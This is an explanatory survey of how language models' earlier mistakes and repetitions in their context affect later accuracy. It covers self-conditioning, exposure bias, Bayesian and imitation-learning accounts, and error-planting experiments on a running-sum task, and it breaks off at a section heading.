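# How language models are affected by their own earlier mistakes and repetitions

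## What it means for a model to be affected by its own errors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible short continuation. To produce an answer, a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Every part of an answer therefore depends on the parts before it, including any that are wrong. One consequence, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls self-conditioning, is that a model becomes more likely to make a new mistake when the text it works from contains its own earlier mistakes. Mistakes also cluster for other reasons, and much of the research is about telling the reasons apart.

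### How output becomes input

The short continuations are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The context is all the text the network receives as input when it computes the next token. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates the process with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the book's simplified example, "all" receives 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program selects "all", that word is added to the context and the network computes new probabilities, with "the" now highest at 0.77. The procedure has no step for deleting a token, so even if the model later writes a correction, the mistake stays in the context.

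A model's output also depends on how each token is selected. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context always gives the same text. Most systems instead draw a token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw approaches greedy decoding. At ordinary temperatures a model may get a sum wrong in one run and right in the next, so experimenters repeat a prompt many times and report error rates.

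In a conversation, the model's earlier replies also become part of its input. According to *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, the interface to Anthropic's Claude models is stateless, so by default the programmer's software resends the full conversation at every turn. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Anthropic's interface also accepts replies that Claude never wrote, so experimenters can write a wrong answer into the model's side of the conversation and measure how the model responds.

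Text in the context can change a model's behavior without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. This is called in-context learning. For example, including a few solved exercises in the prompt often improves the model's answer to the next one. A record of earlier answers has much the same form as a list of solved exercises, so a model might pick up bad habits from a bad record. But Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with incorrect answers can still improve performance, apparently because examples mostly convey the task and the format.

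A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Thinking models, also called reasoning models, have had extra training, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write such steps on their own. The steps are generated text like any other, so an error in them enters the context, though it may not stay there in later turns. Sinha and colleagues removed reasoning from earlier turns when they tested thinking models. Anthropic's *Context windows* now states that whether earlier reasoning stays in the context depends on the model, and under Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* a model can build on its reasoning from previous turns. Results from models that start each turn without their old reasoning may not apply to models that keep it.

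### The definition, with a running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named some of the words and asked for the running total. In their sample conversation, the first two words are worth 88 and −31, so the total is 57. The next two are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39.

Suppose that a model wrote 58 at the first turn. Its second answer could then go wrong in different ways.

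| First total | Second total | Change made at the second turn | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | −39 | −96 | Both turns are correct |
| 58 | −38 | −96 | Inherited error: the new step is correct, the starting point was not |
| 58 | −40 | −98 | New error: the step itself is wrong |
| 58 | −39 | −97 | The true total is back, although the step does not follow from 58 |

An answer of −38 shows only that the model continued from the number it had written. An answer of −40 contains a new error. The last row is harder to interpret, because a model that added all four numbers again would get −39. Sinha and colleagues used a wide range of values so that a model would rarely correct its total by accident.

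Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model makes the correct update at a given turn, even if the previous state was wrong, so −38 counts as a success and −40 as a failure. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given step, so a run that began with 58 has already failed.

A single −40 proves little, since models also slip after a flawless history. Self-conditioning is a difference between two rates:

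P(new error at turn *t*, given earlier errors in the context) > P(new error at turn *t*, given the same context with those errors corrected)

If a model made a wrong update in 2 of 100 runs after writing 57, and in 9 of 100 after writing 58, the difference of seven percentage points would be self-conditioning. The −38 answers would not count toward it.

Task accuracy falls over a long task even when the gap is zero. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability 0.99 to the power *t*, which drops below one half at step 69. Failure on long tasks is therefore not, by itself, evidence of self-conditioning. A decline in turn accuracy is stronger evidence, though it can also have other causes.

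### Other reasons why errors cluster

Inherited errors are the easiest to set aside, provided that each step has a checkable answer, because the experimenter can score the update and ignore the total. When only the final answer is available, inherited errors can't be separated from new ones. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of a correct chain of thought, cut off the rest and made the model continue. The model reached the right answer without commenting on the altered step in 45.3 percent of cases, openly corrected the step in 26.9 percent, and ended with a wrong answer in 27.8 percent. The wrong answers can include both correct calculations from a false number and new mistakes, and the proportion of each can't be determined from the final answers alone.

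Long-context degradation is the loss of accuracy that comes from a longer context even when everything in it is correct. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by putting the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space also lowered accuracy, though by very different amounts. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the same test and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6. Newer models also degrade. *ATLAS* (2026) reports declines between 8,000 and 1 million tokens across 26 models, with relatively milder declines in reasoning models.

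An error late in a conversation always comes with a long context, so a fair comparison holds length fixed. The experimenter prepares two versions of a history of, say, 100 turns, one with correct answers and one with wrong answers. Accuracy lost on the correct version is long-context degradation, and any further loss on the wrong version is self-conditioning.

Changing the length alone is less informative. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates context length from the number of steps in agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the natural context and by 0.40 with a padded one, a difference within statistical noise. The decline was steeper, at 0.69, with a shortened context. Context length therefore does not explain the decline in these agents. However, the comparison does not isolate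 self-conditioning as the cause, because more steps bring both more earlier errors and more results that depend on one another, and a shortened context may lack information the agent needs.

The remaining alternative explanation is the difficulty of the problem. A hard problem can cause both an early and a late error in a model's output without the first causing the second, just as a student who has misunderstood a chapter will get several questions on it wrong. Because difficulty could explain even a strong correlation between early and late errors in transcripts of ordinary use, ruling it out requires an experiment that keeps the problem the same and controls whether the early error appears in the history.

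*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, with 50 attempts at each problem. If only difficulty mattered, the problems that are easier for a model without errors in the context would still be easier with errors added. After two wrong replies, the correlation between scores with and without errors was 0.298 for the open model Gemma2 9B and 0.732 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemma, it fell to nearly zero after ten wrong replies. Difficulty still predicts a good deal for some models, but planted errors can also mislead a model on problems that it otherwise solves with confidence.

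Correcting an error can also test whether it caused later ones, but the effect must be compared with that of substituting a different error. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, but substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. The content of the first claim therefore influenced what came next, but its falsity made no detectable difference. The first error came from missing knowledge, since the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked them separately. The results may differ for facts that models do know.

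An earlier answer can influence a model even when it is right. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" to a question such as whether chess is a game in the model's previous turn, and measured a shift in the log-odds of its answer to a different question. The proper baseline for self-conditioning is therefore a history of correct answers rather than an empty history. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that failed attempts in the context lower accuracy by 10 to 20 percent across 11 models. Because this drop is relative to a fresh start, it can include the effect of having any earlier attempt in the context as well as the effect of the errors.

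### Exposure bias

An older explanation for why a model might cope badly with its own errors is that its training differs from its use. In basic training, the model learns to predict each token of human-written text from the true words before it, but in use it has to work from its own output. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias and warned that errors would quickly accumulate. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) explains how an early mistake can lead the model into a situation it never met in training, where further mistakes are likely. Researchers can measure self-conditioning without knowing whether exposure bias or something else causes it.

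Researchers have disagreed for years about how much exposure bias matters. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared a model's continuations of human-written openings with its continuations of openings it had generated itself. The ratio of their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference texts, stayed within half a percent of 1 and did not grow with the length of the opening. The model also partly recovered from openings whose word order was scrambled.

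In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion to He and colleagues. If ε is the average error per token on human-written context and *T* is the length of the text, the total error is *T*ε when errors do not accumulate, and at worst *T*²ε. In a small version of GPT-2, the total grew at close to the quadratic rate. The two groups measured different things. He and colleagues scored the quality of the text that followed, while Arora and colleagues added up the divergence from a reference model over whole passages. Both studied small models that continued encyclopedia text, a task with no single right answer, so neither result establishes how earlier errors affect a sum or a proof.

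Training has also changed since then. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own text and a teacher model supplies the target for each token. The model is therefore trained on text that includes its own mistakes, which makes the original mismatch smaller.

### Repetition loops

A loop is output that keeps repeating the same text, reasoning step or action without progress. Loops and chains of errors both involve feedback, because what the model has already written makes more of the same likely. A sentence can become more probable each time it recurs. But a repeated sentence may be true, and a chain of errors may never contain the same error twice, as when a wrong answer of 58 is followed by one of −40. Researchers therefore study repetition by tracking the probability of one particular text, and self-conditioning, in which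 errors make further errors more likely, by tracking the rate of new errors of any kind.

The decoding method strongly affects how much a model repeats itself. Arora and colleagues found that greedy decoding scored 0.90 on a measure of repeated four-token sequences, against 0.19 for random sampling at temperature 1. Repetition and error can also coincide, for example when an agent keeps issuing the same failed command.

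### The kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why a text predictor might continue its own errors, but it can't establish how often real models do so. Experiments with planted errors come closest to showing cause and effect. They have used simple calculations, failed attempts at a problem, chains of thought and computer code, but the planted errors may not resemble the ones a model would make. Measurements of probability can detect influences too small to change the answer, and researchers study the network's internals to find the mechanisms behind them. Records of real conversations and agent runs show what happens in practice, but they don't control for difficulty or length. Researchers can also intervene, for example by removing errors from the context or changing the training, to test whether the effect can be reduced and what drawbacks that has.

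## Theory: why a text predictor might continue its own errors

To tell whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers need to know how a long task would go if earlier errors had no effect. The simplest calculation assumes every step has the same risk of failure.

### The constant-error baseline

A model that gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever it wrote before, completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*t* (*p* to the power *t*). The horizon length *H* is the step at which this probability falls below a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*^*t* equal to *s* and solving for *t* gives

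*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

rounded up to a whole step. With *p* = 0.99, the formula gives the 69 steps mentioned earlier for *s* = 0.5, and only 23 if the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time.

When *p* is close to one, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.995 extends the horizon from 69 steps to 139, and raising it to 0.9975 extends it to 277. Sinha and colleagues concluded that ever smaller gains in step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. They noted that the formula assumes step accuracy is constant and independent of what came before, and that the model never corrects itself, so one error fails the whole task.

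Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same reasoning when he called autoregressive language models "doomed" on a slide in March 2023. Autoregressive models generate each token from the ones before it. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 percent, a 500-token answer has less than a 1 percent chance of being correct. LeCun argued that training could reduce *e* but that only a different kind of model would remove the problem.

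Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula follows from its assumptions, so the dispute is over whether errors are independent and impossible to recover from. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The token is also a doubtful choice of unit. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements in which only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant parts of the context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If only 25 of the 500 tokens could ruin the answer, the same 1 percent risk per token would leave it correct 78 percent of the time.

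### When an error raises the error rate

Now suppose that a first error makes later errors more likely, so that a model has a 1 percent chance of erring on each turn until its first error and a 10 percent chance on each turn after it. Over 100 turns, the model averages about 63.4 turns with no earlier error and 36.6 turns with at least one. The expected number of errors is therefore 63.4 × 0.01 + 36.6 × 0.10, or about 4.3.

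| Over 100 turns | Constant 1% error rate | 1%, then 10% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no errors | 37% | 37% |
| Horizon length | 69 turns | 69 turns |
| Expected errors per run | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Expected errors in runs that have any | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Turn accuracy at turn 100 | 99% | 93% |

The first two rows do not change because the higher rate never applies to a run that is still flawless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formula. If λ(*t*) is the chance of a first failure at step *t* when none has happened before, the chance of no failure in *N* steps is

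(1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(*N*))

If any mistake counts as failure, each factor in the probability of success is conditioned on a history without mistakes. Self-conditioning therefore cannot shorten a horizon that ends at the first mistake, but it lowers accuracy on later turns and makes recovery harder. Horizon length therefore doesn't measure how strongly a model self-conditions, and two models with the same horizon can behave very differently after an error. However, if mistakes are counted per turn and a turn includes a long chain of thought, an error early in the reasoning can still contribute to the first wrong answer.

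The same formula helps with tasks on which the share of flawless outputs falls faster than *p*^*t*. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such drops on repetitive tasks, typically at lengths of 10 to 300 items, and models them by linking the correctness of every position to that of every other. Such a drop means that the first error becomes more likely as the output grows. Earlier errors in the output cannot be the reason, because there are none before the first. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the operation by which the network combines information from different parts of the context, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has only two parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it closely matched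 the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on many tasks, with some deviations.

Mistakes in practical work can often be repaired, and then what happens after a mistake matters most. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of final failure. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10 percent of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, about 60 percent have not failed. In both cases, about 5 percent of runs were never contaminated. The numbers are invented, but in this model self-conditioning would do its damage by making recovery rarer or final failure more likely.

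### Why success curves do not settle the matter

One possible test for self-conditioning is whether real agents fail at a constant rate during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a constant failure rate explained agents' measured success well. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human needs. In 2026 Ord withdrew that hypothesis and concluded that failure rates decline as a task goes on, which looks like the opposite of what self-conditioning would produce.

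Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot support the second conclusion either, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 10 percent risk of failure per step and the other half 1 percent, the average risk at the first step is 5.5 percent. By step 21, most runs of the hard tasks have already failed, and the average risk among the remaining runs is 2.2 percent, even though no task has become safer. The average could decline in the same way even if the risk within each task were rising.

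Repeated runs of the same task show how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao used such runs in public data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five frontier models in one release of the data, the results were evidence against a constant or declining failure rate within tasks, under assumptions that the data could not verify. In another release, the result depended on the method used to estimate human completion times. Even if the failure rate does rise within tasks, self-conditioning may not be the cause, because later parts of a task may be harder.

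### Errors as evidence about the writer

If earlier errors do raise a language model's error rate, one possible reason is that the model is trained to predict text. The training data come from many writers, some more careful than others. A page with three arithmetic mistakes probably comes from a careless writer, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to further mistakes. When a model continues its own answers, its earlier mistakes could make new ones more likely in the same way.

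Bayes' theorem makes this precise. It combines a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence, with the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Suppose that 95 percent of writers are careful and err at 1 percent of turns, while 5 percent are careless and err at 30 percent. Before any turns, the predicted error rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 2.5 percent. After *k* errors in ten turns, the odds that the writer is careless are

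(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.30 / 0.01)^*k* × (0.70 / 0.99)^(10 − *k*)

| History | Probability that the writer is careless | Predicted error rate at the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| No turns yet | 5% | 2.5% |
| Ten turns, no errors | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Ten turns, one error | 7% | 2.9% |
| Ten turns, two errors | 75% | 23% |
| Ten turns, three errors | 99% | 30% |

Each error multiplies the odds by 30 and each correct turn multiplies them by about 0.71, so a model that predicted this way would need about ten correct turns to cancel one error. The response is also far from proportional to the number of errors, since the second error in ten turns matters much more than the first.

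Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested whether models respond to examples this way. (This is not the Arora who studied exposure bias.) Their formula predicts how the probability of a behavior grows with the number of examples in the prompt. It uses a prior for each behavior, the probability of an example under each behavior, and an efficiency *K*, which sets how much evidence each example contributes. They trained small networks on sequences from five known random processes, fitted the formula to the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest. The formula's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for three others. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, however, it fitted about as well as the alternatives. They therefore say the Bayesian interpretation is compatible with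 how models behave, but do not claim to have proved it.

They also compared the open model Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behavior, but enough examples in the prompt still produced the behavior. If careless calculation works the same way, a model trained to be accurate would start with a low predicted error rate, but enough mistakes could still raise it. This is an extrapolation, because the experimenters supplied the examples in these experiments rather than using the model's own errors.

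The Bayesian account suggests why larger models may self-condition more. A larger model is better at using its context, so each error may have more effect on its estimate of what kind of text it is continuing. In the worked example, after three errors in ten turns, a model that gave each turn its full weight would predict an error rate of 30 percent, while one that gave each turn a quarter of that weight would predict about 9 percent. Sinha and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way. In the synthetic experiments of Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, fine-tuning also shifted the priors of larger models more slowly, so the same amount of corrective training might leave more of the unwanted behavior in a larger model. But larger models make fewer errors to begin with, so greater sensitivity to errors need not mean more errors in total.

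If a model draws every turn from its own Bayesian forecast, its average accuracy does not decline. In the example, 5 percent of runs would turn out careless and 95 percent careful, and the error rate averaged over all runs would be 2.5 percent at both the first turn and the hundredth. The account explains why errors cluster in some runs and why planted errors would lower accuracy, but it does not explain a decline in average accuracy over turns. Slips that the forecast does not include would be enough to cause one. A model that sometimes miscalculates in addition to its predicted errors would make more errors than it forecast, and each one would count as further evidence of a careless writer.

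### When a model's own words are not evidence

Treating the text so far as evidence makes sense when somebody else wrote it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe the error a model makes when it treats its own output the same way, which they call self-delusion. In their simplest example, a prize is in one of two boxes, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is one half.

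A second example has five slot machines, one of which pays more often than the others. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. A model that counted its own earlier choices as if the expert had made them settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. A model that learned only from the payouts moved toward the best machine in all three. According to Ortega and colleagues, more data or a more powerful model would not remove the problem, because the mistake is treating the model's own choices as evidence of what the expert knew. But the effect is small when the context already contains what the expert knew. In the running-sum task, the prompt contains everything needed for the correct answer, so a model that used it properly would gain little from using its own earlier answers.

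It is unclear whether today's models treat their own text as evidence in this way. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models are more certain about the next token when the preceding text is their own than when another model wrote it, and that this difference appears only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-trained models therefore respond to who wrote a text, which they would have to do to discount their own mistakes. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found a pattern closer to Bayesian inference. When a model's prompt did not match the character that had written a text, the model predicted the text poorly at first and better as more of it accumulated. The paper calls its Bayesian interpretation speculative, and neither result shows how a model treats errors specifically.

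### The cost of leaving familiar text

The imitation-learning account starts with situations missing from a model's training data. Imitation learning trains a program on records of an expert's decisions. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, copies the expert's action in each recorded situation. In a 2022 study of exposure bias, Arora and colleagues showed that basic language-model training is a form of behavior cloning in which the context is the situation and the next token is the action. This let them apply a result that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010.

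Suppose a program errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong as well. A first error at step 1 of *T* then produces *T* errors, one at step 2 produces *T* − 1, and so on. Multiplying each of these counts by ε and adding them gives about ε*T*²/2, which is within Ross and Bagnell's limit of ε*T*². Over 100 steps with an error rate of 1 percent, a program would average 1 error if errors did not accumulate and about 37 if it never recovered. The two-rate example, with 4.3, lies between them. The quadratic bound is thus an upper limit, and the actual number of errors depends on how well the program performs after its first one.

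Arora and colleagues found that accumulated error grew almost quadratically in a small GPT-2, which suggests that the model handled its own errors poorly. With greedy decoding, accumulated error was 61 percent higher than the level expected without accumulation. With random sampling, it was 39 percent higher. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this excess because it scores each token after a human-written context.

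More recent theory has narrowed the conditions under which the quadratic bound applies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use, can have a guarantee that does not depend explicitly on the length of the task. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the results of behavior cloning depended strongly on task length when the learner could see less than the expert, and suggests that this kind of mismatch matters more than a shortage of examples.

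The expert must also be reliable, which human writers are not. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyzed an expert whose actions are replaced by noise with probability η. For a learner that only imitates recorded examples, the number of examples needed to match the noise-free expert grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^*H*, where *H* is the number of steps in the task. At 1 percent noise, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. If the learner instead acts for itself and asks the noisy expert what to do in the situations it reaches, the number grows only polynomially with *H*. This second method also did much better in their experiments with a noisy teacher. The tasks included adding 31 numbers and solving school mathematics problems.

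### The self-recovery objection

A model that strays from familiar text may also recover. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al.) replaced 30 percent of the tokens in human-written openings with random ones, and the quality of the continuations fell by only about 10 percent. The model recovered partially from scrambled openings, and recovered further as it wrote more. Human raters scored continuations of the model's own openings almost the same as continuations of human ones, with averages of 3.72 and 3.74 out of 5 for the shortest openings.

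He and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that exposure bias is severe. It would be severe only if a model often wrote the openings that it continues badly. But an opening that a model continues badly is probably rare in the training data, so a model trained on those data should seldom write it.

The objection is weaker for calculations, which have a single right answer. In an encyclopedia article, a model can drop a damaged sentence and start a good one, but in a running sum it may have to notice a mistake before it can return to the correct total. As He and colleagues point out, a model that ignored all earlier words would also pass their tests easily. Their results do show that text doesn't have to keep getting worse after bad context, which rules out the quadratic bound as a general forecast.

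### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about what should help.

| Account | Larger models | Reinforcement learning | Clearing the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Fewer errors, with no change after a mistake | Helps only by lowering the error rate | No effect |
| Inference about the writer | Possibly a stronger response to each error | Lowers the prior for careless text, though many errors could outweigh it | Helps after errors, harms after a clean record |
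| Imitation learning | Fewer first errors, but not necessarily better recovery | Helps, because the model practices on its own output | Helps if it removes unfamiliar text |
| Self-recovery | Little accumulation at any size | Little accumulation left to remove | Little benefit once enough new text follows the error |

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured how a model's uncertainty grows, and the quality of its text declines, as it writes more. Across models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated error at a similar rate to the smaller ones, which supports the view that scale alone does not improve recovery. This result agrees with the imitation-learning account, but the paper studied text in general and did not test the Bayesian prediction about visible mistakes.

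The Bayesian and imitation-learning explanations differ most clearly on the effect of changing the history. In the Bayesian example, deleting a ten-turn history with three errors lowers the predicted error rate from 30 to 2.5 percent, while replacing the errors with correct answers lowers it to 1 percent. A corrected history should therefore work better than an empty one. Imitation learning gives no reason to expect this unless the empty history is itself unfamiliar to the model. An experiment comparing the two histories would have to account for models performing worse with long contexts, which favors the empty history, and for the fact that deletion may remove information the next step needs.

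Reinforcement learning is harder to use as a test because several accounts predict that it helps. It gives a model practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which should help if the imitation-learning account is right. It may also, as Sinha and colleagues suggest, shift the model from producing the most likely continuation toward producing a successful one, which would weaken the inference about the writer. They found no self-conditioning in the thinking models they tested, but those models also started each turn without their earlier reasoning, so either the training or the missing text could explain the result.

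## Experiments that plant errors in a long series of simple steps

If earlier errors cause later ones, changing only the errors in a model's history should change how often it makes a mistake at the next step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with the running-sum task. They wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, chose how many were wrong, and measured how often the model's next update was correct.

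### The task and the decline in ordinary runs

The task mainly tests execution, meaning carrying out steps that the model can already do. The prompt contains the whole dictionary, so the model needs no outside knowledge, and each turn lists the words to add, so it has nothing to plan. The prompt also includes three solved examples and an instruction to write only the total, which rules out working through the sum in writing.

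In the main experiment, each turn named one word. Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), and ran each model 100 times. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, that would imply an accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Turn accuracy, which does not count inherited errors, also fell as the runs went on.

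Some of the mistakes were in formatting. Qwen3-8B, for example, sometimes wrote a whole sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" where only the answer belonged. For most models, such mistakes were too rare to explain the decline.

In both families, larger models had longer horizons. One possible reason is that a larger network does the same calculation in several places, so individual errors cancel out. To imitate this, Sinha and colleagues drew several answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn and kept the most common one, but accuracy barely improved. If a model was right 95 percent of the time and its errors were independent, a vote of five answers would be right about 99.9 percent of the time. The small gain suggests that the answers often shared the same mistakes. Changing the temperature also made little difference to the trends, so randomness in choosing tokens is probably not the main cause of the decline.

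### Lookup, addition and prefix sums

At each step, the model must find the word's value, read the previous total and add the two. Sinha and colleagues also tested models on lookup alone, addition alone, and a running total without the dictionary (a prefix sum). Over many turns, models were much more accurate on each of these simpler tasks than on the full task.

Combining operations lowers accuracy even if none of them becomes harder. If each of three operations succeeded 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the full step would succeed about 97 percent of the time, and the horizon would shrink from 69 steps to 23. The simpler tasks show that the models had the basic skills, but they reveal little about self-conditioning, because a model that rarely makes mistakes rarely has one in its context.

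### Rewriting the history

To separate the effect of errors from that of a long context, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They set the share of these replies that were wrong, called the induced error rate, and compared accuracy at turn 100. They used a history with no errors as the baseline, to measure how much the long context alone reduced accuracy.

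Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the induced error rate rose. With 100 runs, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a comparison of two error rates could miss a moderate effect. The consistent decline across several error rates and models is stronger evidence than one such comparison.

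This decline also helps to assess the Bayesian account. In the earlier example with careful and careless writers, 5 errors in 99 turns would leave the predicted error rate at 1 percent. Twenty errors would raise it to 30 percent, and further errors would not raise it any more. If a model keeps getting worse as errors become more common, either it distinguishes more than two degrees of carelessness or something other than inference about the writer is involved.

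### The effect of model size

After a history with no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, so size helps with long contexts on this task. But size did not remove self-conditioning. Kimi-K2 (about 1 trillion parameters), DeepSeek-V3 (about 670 billion) and Qwen3-235B all became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. None of the three wrote out reasoning in this test.

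Sinha and colleagues' results support well their claim that a larger model is not enough to solve the problem. Their stronger claim, that self-conditioning increases with size, is harder to judge because larger models have more accuracy to lose. For example, if a history full of errors lowered a small model's accuracy from 60 to 40 percent and a large model's from 98 to 70 percent, the large model would lose more, 28 points against 20, but would still be right far more often.

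The experiment also plants errors at the same rate for every model, a rate that larger models would seldom reach on their own. It therefore measures how sensitive a model is to errors, not how much errors harm its performance in an ordinary run.

### Thinking models

Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning. When Sinha and colleagues turned reasoning on, accuracy at turn 100 was about the same at every induced error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

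The paper's wording has become more careful since September 2025. The first abstract stated that thinking models "do not self-condition". The later one says that thinking "mitigates" the effect, although the body of that version still says that thinking fixes it. The milder wording is safer because an error rate that looks flat can still be rising slightly. A model that makes no mistakes in 100 runs could have a true error rate of up to about 3 percent, and a sample of that size would not reveal a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent.

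Sinha and colleagues suggest that either reinforcement learning or removing old reasoning from the history could explain the stable accuracy. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier turns.

The same Qwen3 networks self-condition with thinking off, so reinforcement learning can't have removed the tendency altogether. At most, it taught them to write reasoning that earlier wrong answers don't affect. The removal of old reasoning can't explain the difference between thinking on and off either, since the history contained only final answers in both modes. The difference at turn 100 was that the thinking model wrote new reasoning before it answered. Removing the old reasoning may still have mattered because it kept the model from seeing earlier faulty calculations.

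Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an ordinary model to reason step by step, did not have the same benefit. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 models stopped reasoning when the earlier turns contained only answers, even though the instructions still asked for reasoning. They therefore put reasoning into every earlier turn and used a program to write versions with errors. Gemma3 still became less accurate as the error rate rose.

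This test was harder to control. If the experimenter changes only the final answer, the correct reasoning above contradicts it, and the model may learn not to rely on its own reasoning. If the experimenter changes the reasoning too, they have to choose between a false lookup and a false addition, which may have different effects. Full reasoning also takes up much more of the context. Because of these problems, Sinha and colleagues base their main conclusions on the other experiments.

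The Qwen3 and Gemma3 experiments differ in model family, training and whether old reasoning stayed in the context, so their results don't show which of these matters. A better test would give one thinking model the same wrong answers twice, once with the faulty reasoning behind them and once without. The result would matter in practice because some current systems keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context.

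### Many steps in one turn

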